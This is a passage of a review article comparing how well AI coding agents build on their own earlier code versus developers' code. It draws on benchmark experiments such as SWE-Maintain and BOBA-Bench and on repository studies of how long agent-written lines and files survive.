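The instructions could bias both models in the same way. Each restored version gets one main label, and when several apply, changes to input checks and error handling take priority over almost all the others. A version that differs from the original in many ways is therefore likely to get one of these labels, so they may partly identify functions that the agent reproduced badly in general.

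The four models are also out of date. Newer models may make fewer silent changes when they rewrite a function, or detect more of them later, which could shrink the gap even if they structure code no better. In a later paired study with two newer models, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage once an agent's starting code passed all earlier tests.

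## Separating inherited mistakes from code that is hard to change

In CodeThread, the existing tests were the only check on an agent's restored code, and some of that code contained mistakes that spoiled a later change. Two newer experiments, SWE-Maintain by Pan and colleagues and BOBA-Bench by Cuadron and Gupta, have hidden tests for every earlier task as well, so the researchers know whether an agent's starting code already contained a detectable mistake.

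### One follow-on task from two histories

SWE-Maintain has 100 chains of three tasks, drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects. Four-fifths of the tasks are bug fixes, new features or changes in behaviour, and a typical instruction is 24 words long. An agent attempts each follow-on task (the second and third in a chain) twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once starting from its own, even if its own were wrong.

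Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

| Result | From developers' code | From the agent's own code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task solved (identical code) | 42% | 43% | +1.8 (0.0 to +3.7) |
| Follow-on task solved | 46% | 40% | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) |
| Follow-on task solved and all earlier tests pass | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |

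The rates in the first two rows are averages over the ten combinations of system and model. All ten solved fewer follow-on tasks when they started from their own code, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because the small difference on the first task is in the opposite direction. The gap also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, where the starting code contained two of the agent's changes instead of one.

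### Starting code that already fails a test

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own starting code failed a test of earlier work. The next table separates these pairs from those with verified code. The last row also leaves out 10 tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already completed and 18 for which the researchers couldn't check whether this was so.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
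|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has inherited failures | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) |
| verified | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) |
| verified, new task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) |

Agents almost never repaired an inherited failure, so only 1.9% of the attempts in the first row passed every test. Much of the 21.9-point gap follows from the scoring rule, but agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. These pairs account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points that agents lost on new tasks overall.

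Some of these failures are not ordinary programming mistakes. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26%, the tests required a name or function signature that the agent's code lacked and that a 24-word instruction may not have mentioned. In 38%, the code ran but did the wrong thing. When Pan and colleagues counted only this last kind, agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often when starting from their own code (−7.7 to −1.0), so mismatched names don't explain the whole effect.

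This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, who also traced many later failures to an agent's earlier mistakes.

The gap disappears on verified code. Pan and colleagues conclude that such code is as good a starting point as the developers' own, and that their data rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point. That limit applies only to the score that also requires earlier tests to pass. On the new task alone, the interval extends to −3.8 points, which would be a loss of about one in every fifteen successes. The scores differ because agents working on their own verified code were less likely to break earlier behaviour.

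SWE-Maintain is also not very sensitive to code structure, because its changes are small. A typical project has about 1,700 lines, so if the agents' changes were roughly as short as the developers', the two starting versions were about 98 or 99% identical.

### How an agent repeated its own mistake

One of the projects, python_unidiff, reads diffs, which are text files listing the changes between two versions of a file. The first task was to add a function that builds the library's main object, a `PatchSet`, from text. The developers wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split the text into lines with a standard Python function that discards the newline characters at the end of each line. The library needs those characters, so the hidden tests failed.

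The next task was to let users pass text directly when they create a `PatchSet`. Starting from the developers' code, the agent wrapped the text and passed the tests. When it started from its own code, however, it found the line-splitting function it had written, used the same method, and failed for the same reason. The faulty function's body is one line, so it would have been easy to change if the agent had known it was wrong.

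### Which earlier changes helped or harmed

Among the 619 pairs in the last row of the table, the agent succeeded only from its own code in 53 and only from the developers' code in 36. Pan and colleagues looked for properties of its earlier change that predict these cases. They measured six:

- how much longer it was than the developers' change
- how far the two changes differed in the files they edited
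- how much it overlapped with the functions that the next task would need
- the cognitive complexity of the changed code
- how many other parts of the program depended on that code
- whether it edited files that usually change together in the project's history

The clearest predictor was how much the agent's own code overlapped with the functions needed for the next task. When overlap was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the agent would succeed only when starting from its own code were 2.2 times as high. On tasks it solved from both versions, higher overlap also went with 14% fewer tokens and 7% fewer model requests, probably because the agent had already done some of the groundwork. However, developers can't use overlap as a guide for writing code because they can't measure it until they know the next task.

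Success from the agent's code alone was also more likely when that code was less complex than the developers' version. This is only a weak hint that structure matters, because the researchers tested 24 relationships and about one would look significant by chance.

None of the six properties predicted failure on the agent's code, but with only 36 such cases, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The interval for extra length, for example, runs from roughly halving the odds of failure to multiplying them by 2.7.

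### The settings of BOBA-Bench

BOBA-Bench has longer chains and larger tasks. Each of its 280 chains consists of 20 requests from the history of one of 140 Python projects. A typical request requires changes to 73 lines in three files. Language models wrote the specifications from the tests the developers had added, without seeing the developers' code. The median specification is about 500 words long.

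Cuadron and Gupta use several settings:

- Autonomous: the agent works through all 20 requests on its own code, in a fresh conversation each time, and nobody tells it whether a request succeeded.
- Agent code and human code: the agent attempts one request on verified code. In the first case it wrote the code for the earlier requests itself, retrying until each one passed. In the second, the developers wrote it.
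- Silent continuation: the agent attempts the next request on top of work that has just failed its tests, and nobody mentions the failure.
- Failure message (the paper's "Verified" setting): after a failure, the agent learns only that verification failed, and gets one chance to repair the code before the next request.
- Review: a model judges whether a finished solution is correct.

In the autonomous setting, ten models made eight attempts at each chain. On average, 51% of attempts ended with a program that passed every test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, at 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 39.2%.

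The abstract contrasts the 51% with a 95% success rate on single requests, but most of that drop comes from small failure rates compounding over 20 requests. The researchers needed the other settings to find out whether the agents' code caused any of the failures.

### Verified code written by agents and by developers

To compare agent and human code, Cuadron and Gupta stopped after 4, 9 and 14 requests. At each point, an agent attempted the next request eight times on its own verified code and eight times on the developers' code. The study covered eleven models, with about 300 comparison points each.

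On average, the models completed 94.2% of requests when they started from the developers' code and 93.2% when they started from their own. The difference ranged from 3.6 points lower with their own code for Claude Opus 5 to 0.8 points higher for GPT-6 Astra. The disadvantage was statistically significant for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, and remained so after the researchers excluded requests that the starting code already satisfied.

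When success rates are this high, a gap of a few percentage points matters more than it seems to. Claude Opus 5 failed 5.2% of requests when starting from the developers' code and 8.8% when starting from its own, about two-thirds more. If those rates applied throughout a 20-request chain, its chance of finishing without a failure would be 34% with the developers' code and 16% with its own. The average gap of one point would lower the chance from 30% to 24%. So agent code may be "nearly" as good a base, as the paper puts it, and still cause a noticeable share of the failures in a long project.

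The measurements after 14 requests are the most informative about structure. A typical chain adds about 2,200 lines to a program that starts with about 1,200, so by then much of the program is the agent's own work. For the five models that Cuadron and Gupta tested first, the gaps at this stage ranged from −3.3 to +2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. There is no sign that verified agent code becomes a worse base as it grows, but the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Fable 5, the interval includes a disadvantage as large as 7.9 points.

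Like any comparison on verified code, this one under-represents harder projects, because a chain drops out if the agent can't get every earlier request to pass within a limited number of retries.

The researchers repeated the comparison but left the tests from earlier requests in the repository for the agent to run. For the two models with clean data, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose by 4 to 5 points whether they started from their own code or the developers'. The gap between the two starting points hardly changed and was smaller than this gain, so access to the earlier tests helped these models more than replacing their code with the developers' would have.

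### The effect of an undetected mistake

In the silent-continuation setting, the agent starts from code that has just failed its tests. The table shows how often the next request failed. It counts only failures of that request's own tests, so the old mistake doesn't automatically count as a new failure. All figures except those from the developers' code come from runs in one continuous conversation.

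| Model | Fails after verified work | Fails after an undetected mistake | Same requests, from developers' code | Remaining difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested | |
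| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested | |

The failure rate rose by 18 points on average, partly because the requests were harder. For the three models that also attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code, adjusting for difficulty reduced the average rise from 19 points to 14. For Claude Fable 5 alone, the adjusted difference could be due to chance.

The adjusted differences were also large, at 14 to 26 points, when the new request didn't involve the code from the failed request. This is surprising if the harm comes from building directly on a mistake. One possible explanation is that a missing function stops a whole file of tests from running, including tests of unrelated behaviour. However, the intervals are very wide, and one reaches zero.

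Many of the mistakes are regressions. In the autonomous setting, 44% of first failures broke something that had worked before, and 85% of those broke a feature from an earlier request in the same chain. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol added three decorators (markers that give a function extra behaviour) to cleo, a library for command-line programs. Each decorator could register a command on its own. The next request was for a way to combine them. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw that the decorators had only just been added to the project, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two earlier tests failed.

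Regressions are hard to attribute to either mistakes or structure, because poorly separated code is easier to break by accident. In cleo, though, the agent read and understood the relevant code but didn't know that anyone relied on the old behaviour. The comparisons on verified code also count broken earlier tests as failures, so they would show if agent code were unusually easy to break.

The agents had little chance of catching these mistakes themselves. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Reviews by another model didn't help much either. Seven of the ten models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong solutions, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

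### Telling the agent that verification failed

If undetected mistakes cause much of the harm, reporting them should reduce it. Cuadron and Gupta tried this in several settings, and the repair rates differed considerably between them.

| Setting | What the percentage measures | Bare message | Message that names the failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| one continuous conversation, one message after a failure | failed requests repaired | 29–45% (five models) | 46–47% (two models) |
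| fresh conversation for the repair, one message after a failure | failed requests repaired | 13–17% (two models) | 37–45% (the same two) |
| fresh conversations, a message after every failure in a chain | newly failing tests that pass after the next request | 28–60% (ten models) | not tested |

Repairs are harder in a fresh conversation because the agent no longer remembers the work it has to fix. The figures in the last row are higher because it counts individual tests, while the other rows count a request as repaired only if all its failing tests pass. Without any message, agents in the last row's setting repaired 8 to 30% of the newly failing tests.

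With fresh conversations and a message after every failure, the share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gains ranged from 1 to 22 points and were statistically significant for seven of the ten models. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point.

The results after repairs support the view that inherited mistakes matter more than code structure. In the continuous conversation, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23 to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Although the repaired code was still the agent's own, the next request failed about as rarely as it did when the code had been correct from the start. But the repaired mistakes were probably the easier ones, so the repair itself may not explain the whole difference.

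### Why CodeThread found a larger gap

On verified code, agents lost about 1 point on average in both SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench. In CodeThread, where the agent's code had also passed the existing tests, the four models lost 5.5 points on average. The experiments differ in several ways, and no study has tested which differences matter, so the explanations below are inferences.

One possibility is that newer models write better code or are better at spotting oddities in their own code. The table lists the gaps for models from three companies, in order of release within each cell.

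| Company | CodeThread | BOBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: −6.2 | Opus 4.8: −3.3; Fable 5: −2.3; Opus 5: −3.6; Opus 5.5: −0.6 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM 4.7: −9.6 | GLM-5.2: −2.6; GLM-5.3: −0.6; GLM-5.3-Flash: +0.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 0.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: +0.4; GPT-6 Astra: +0.8; GPT-6.1 Sol: +0.6 |

The gap is smaller for the newest Anthropic and Zhipu models, and OpenAI's models show no disadvantage in either experiment. These results are only suggestive, because most differences between models in BOBA-Bench are within their margins of error and the two columns come from different tasks.

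Another likely reason is that CodeThread's tests miss more mistakes. Most of its evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, and Cuadron and Gupta found that only 49% of the tasks in that benchmark have any regression tests, compared with 98% in SWE-bench Verified. CodeThread could therefore accept an agent's restored function on about half of the SWE-bench Pro tasks without requiring any existing test to pass. Patel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the tasks shared by all four models, their average gap was 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Missed mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 did no worse on its own code in SWE-bench Pro. Separate results for tasks with and without regression tests would help settle the question.

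In BOBA-Bench and SWE-Maintain, by contrast, the hidden tests target the behaviour that the agent has just added, but they can still miss problems. In another SWE-Maintain project, parse_crontab, the first task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has some names that the old code used. The developers redefined those names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the task required it. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. But the developers' later commits added code that used the old names, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version.

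Pan and colleagues attribute the missing names to a requirement that the agent overlooked. But the problem comes at least partly from the benchmark, because the developers wrote the later code to fit their own version. If they had been building on the agent's version, they would have noticed the missing names immediately.

The choice of tasks may also matter. CodeThread's filter favours restored functions that contain some mistake, while Cuadron and Gupta's filtering works in the other direction. After their evaluation runs, they removed 14 chains from six projects because a model had failed a hidden test when building on its own code but passed it when building on the developers' code. They reasoned that the test must depend on details of the developers' version. That may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if the agent's code were worse to build on. The removal could therefore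 have hidden part of a true gap, though probably a small part.

A true drop of 2 or 3 points on verified code would be compatible with much of this evidence. It lies within SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone, is close to the BOBA-Bench figures for several models, and isn't far from CodeThread's result on SWE-bench Verified.

### What "as good a base" covers

Pan and colleagues write that verified agent code puts "subsequent agents" at no measurable disadvantage. But in both experiments, agents worked only on their own code or the developers' code, not on code written by other agents.

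The projects are small. Half of the BOBA-Bench chains start from programs of about 1,200 lines or fewer, which an agent can read in full at the start of every session. Structure probably matters more in programs too large for that. All the projects are in Python. The evidence on verified code covers at most two earlier changes in SWE-Maintain and 14 in BOBA-Bench.

As in CodeThread, the agents didn't have to design much. They worked inside programs that people had already laid out, and BOBA-Bench's specifications name the modules, classes and functions that the tests use, so the agent's version keeps part of the developers' design.

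"As good as the developers' code" may also be a modest standard. The typical project in BOBA-Bench has 46 GitHub stars, and about one chain in seven comes from a part of the project's history with only one author. Many such projects have probably never had a strict reviewer, and agent code might look worse when compared with carefully maintained software.

No person read or edited the code in either experiment, and Cuadron and Gupta note that their tests don't measure readability. Pan and colleagues nevertheless advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, not by reviewing agent code for style or "structural drift". Their results support running the tests but are a poor reason to stop reviewing structure in a project where people will have to understand the code.

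## Later changes to agent-written code in public repositories

Projects that merge an agent's code later change some of it. These changes are follow-on tasks that people and agents carry out as part of ordinary maintenance. They are more realistic than benchmark tasks, but nobody makes the same change to an agent's version and a person's version of the same code, so comparisons between the two are much less reliable.

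### Following lines after a merge

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 GitHub projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They chose projects where agents and people had each opened at least ten pull requests and agents had been active for at least three months. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author name, email or signature matched a known tool. Claude Code, for example, adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. They counted code that a developer pasted from a chatbot as human because it leaves no such trace.

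For each added line, the researchers replayed the later commits and updated the line's position whenever the code above it grew or shrank. They recorded the first commit that changed or deleted the line, and checked the result with git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line. If a later commit edits three lines of a 20-line tax function in the receipt program, 17 lines survive.

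By the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of people's lines had survived. This comparison is misleading, because the agents' lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. Survival analysis corrects for this by comparing lines of the same age. For each day after merging, it divides the number of lines that change on that day by the number still unchanged and under observation. The result is called the hazard, and the hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for people's lines. If the ratio stays constant over time, then:

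S_agent(t) = S_human(t)^HR

Here S(t) is the share of lines still unchanged t days after merging.

When Xia and Miller compared lines only within the same project, they found a hazard ratio of 1.11 for agents' lines relative to people's, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.45. If 70% of people's lines survive for six months, a ratio of 1.11 means 67% of agents' lines do. The ends of the interval correspond to 74% and 60%, so the result shows no clear difference but is compatible with a fairly large one in either direction.

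### More bug fixes

Xia and Miller also classified each later commit by purpose, using the types of file it changed and keywords in its message, with a language model for unclear cases. Corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier commits) affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than people's (HR 1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12). The absolute difference is small. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, too few to affect the overall survival rate much.

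This fits the controlled experiments, in which agents' undetected mistakes did more measurable harm than the structure of their verified code. Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code, and 51% more high-severity warnings, which again suggests that the commits contained more mistakes when projects merged them.

However, the finding depends on correctly identifying bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied a similar design to 215 other projects and found a corrective hazard ratio of 0.68 when keyword rules classified the commits and 1.37 when language models did. Neither figure was statistically significant. One commit message in that dataset begins with "fix:", but the commit only restyles 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin so that they pass a formatting check. The keyword rules counted it as a bug fix, but two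 of the three language models did not.

Xia and Miller's classifier agreed almost perfectly with human labels, but they checked it on only 100 commits. Even with correct labels, a line that changes during a bug fix isn't necessarily faulty, since a developer may rewrite the working code around a mistake.

### Differences between projects

Xia and Miller report that the hazard ratio varies widely between projects and that almost none of this variation is due to chance. They probably understate the role of chance, because their estimates for each project treat every line as independent, even though one commit can change hundreds of lines. In one project in the *Revisiting* dataset, later commits changed 17% of 332 agent lines and 93% of 296 human lines. In another, they changed 73% of 30 agent lines and 1% of 1,068 human lines. A few commits could have produced these differences.

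Agents' lines tended to change sooner, relative to people's, in projects that merged a larger share of their pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. This is weak evidence for the value of review, because the interval only just excludes no effect and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained 6% of the variation. The paper also says that weaker testing seemed to have a similar effect, but its own estimate is in the opposite direction. The ratio tended to be higher in projects where tests made up more of the changed files, although this result was not significant.

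### Who makes the changes

In Xia and Miller's study, close to half of the bug-fixing changes to agent-written lines came from other agent commits. The agents' share was much smaller in *Revisiting*, where people made almost nine in ten of the later commits to agent code. Likely reasons for the gap are that Xia and Miller chose projects where agents were regularly active, followed them for five months longer while agent use was growing, and counted a commit as an agent's if it named an agent as co-author. Counting lines instead of commits doesn't explain the gap, because it made the agents' share in *Revisiting* even smaller.

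Some of these changes finish the original task rather than maintain the code. When Devin modified its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the original feature or fix, or were the next in a series of similar changes. A project that splits one feature into several pull requests will therefore appear to revise its code more often than one that merges it all at once.

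### A study that found fewer changes to agents' files

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects over the same period. They collected 3,238 later commits, an average of 3.0 per agent file and 3.3 per human file. In the first month, agent files received about half as many commits as human files, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Each change to an agent file also tended to affect a smaller share of the file.

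New features were the largest category of changes to agents' files, at 22% of commits, compared with 15% for people's files. Bug fixes made up 12% of commits to agents' files and 17% of commits to people's files, or 0.36 and 0.56 bug-fixing commits per file. Xia and Miller found the opposite. The table shows how the two studies' designs differ.

| | Xia and Miller | Sawada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
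| Unit | every line that a commit adds | newly created files, up to ten of each kind per project |
| Projects | at least 10 stars and sustained agent activity | more than 100 stars |
| Code counts as an agent's if | the commit names an agent | an agent's own account made the commit |
| Age of the code | up to 13 months | at least 6 months, with monthly comparisons for the first 6 |
| Measure of bug fixing | how soon bug-fixing commits change a line | the share of commits that fix bugs |

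Suppose an agent and a person each add a 100-line file to the receipt program. The agent's file later needs one fix, which rewrites 60 lines, and the person's file needs three fixes of five lines each. The agent's file then has a third as many fix commits as the person's, but four times as many lines changed.

Counting commits to a file includes changes to lines that somebody else added later. Sawada and colleagues studied only new files, so they left out agents' edits to existing ones, where a mistake may be more likely to break something that already works. The studies also cover different ways of working with agents. A developer who runs Claude Code and commits the result under their own name appears in Xia and Miller's agent group but not in Sawada and colleagues'.

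*Revisiting* tried approximations of both designs on the same 215 projects. When it tracked lines, it found no significant difference between agents and people (HR 0.92). When it tracked files, it found fewer changes to files from agents that a developer supervises, such as GitHub Copilot, and slightly more to files from Devin. The original studies therefore probably disagree partly because they chose different projects and agents, and not only because they counted changes differently.

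### Large pull requests

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier study of those 215 projects by the same researchers, shows how much the result depends on weighting. Agents' lines changed later than people's when every pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.75 to 0.93), but the difference was not significant when every line counted equally (hazard ratio 0.91, interval 0.69 to 1.20).

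The two results differ because a few pull requests are enormous. One of Devin's added 36,537 lines, about 42% of all its code in the study, and later commits changed fewer than 5% of those lines. In a comparison across all projects, leaving out this pull request raised Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, although neither value was significant. Both results are valid, because weighting by pull request describes a typical contribution and weighting by line describes most of the code.

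How a study calculates its uncertainty matters just as much. *Revisiting* made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and people's across projects. When the analysis treated lines as independent, 15 comparisons showed Devin's code changing significantly sooner. When it allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, about as many as expected by chance.

The results for supervised agents were more consistent, with 42 of 44 estimates suggesting that their code lasts longer than human-written code. But projects merged most of the agents' code later in the year than the human-written code. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same project and month, the hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24), so timing may explain part of the difference.

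### Problems that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems rather than lines of code. They ran static analysis tools on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits by AI tools in 6,299 projects. About 9% of the commits introduced new warnings, 484,366 in total. Nine in ten of these warnings were for code smells, such as unused variables or code that catches every type of error without distinguishing between them.

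Of the warnings that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for warnings more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). If the older and newer warnings are comparable, this suggests that most warnings that disappear do so early, and those that survive this period tend to stay.

The study has no human comparison group, because the researchers doubted they could find code free of undeclared AI help. Its results therefore don't show whether agents leave more problems behind than people do. The study counts a warning as resolved even if someone deleted the whole file. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 14% of the warnings were false alarms.

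Like other technical debt, a code smell causes trouble only when someone works on that code, but an outright mistake can do harm immediately. In firecrawl, a tool for extracting data from websites, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line, until the maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Overall, AI commits slightly reduced the number of code smells but increased the number of correctness and security problems.

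### What the number of changes can't show

Bad structure can shorten the life of code, but only if a later change exposes it, like the second tax rate in the receipt program. Code that is easy to extend may also change more often, because developers are more willing to add features to it.

Code that rarely changes is just as ambiguous. If nobody has edited the receipt program's discount function for a year, it may work correctly, or the shop may have stopped offering discounts. The function may also be so confusing that developers avoid it and add their changes elsewhere. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out disuse or avoidance as reasons why agents' files changed less.

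How often code changes also depends on which file it is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files with agent code would change after the merge. A model that used only a file's size and recent history ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that used the words in the code. Files that had changed often before the merge tended to change again, whatever the agent had added.

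Developers don't assign work to agents at random. In the same study, 36% of supervised agents' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of people's, and such lines tend to last longer. Adjusting for this and for each file's history reduced the difference between supervised agents and people by about a fifth (the hazard ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.81). But the researchers couldn't adjust for how difficult or important a task was. If developers keep the riskiest work for themselves, their code will need more fixes even if they write it as well as the agents do.

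The human group isn't purely human either. In a sample of 200 pull requests from it, *Revisiting* estimated that 5.5% showed signs of undeclared AI help. The true figure would be higher if some AI help left no trace.

The main limitation of commit data is that it doesn't show how much effort a change took. A three-line change may have taken five minutes or two days, and the only way to find out is to run an experiment that times the developer or counts an agent's tokens. A developer who attempts a change and gives up may leave no commit at all, so the code that is hardest to modify can look the most stable.
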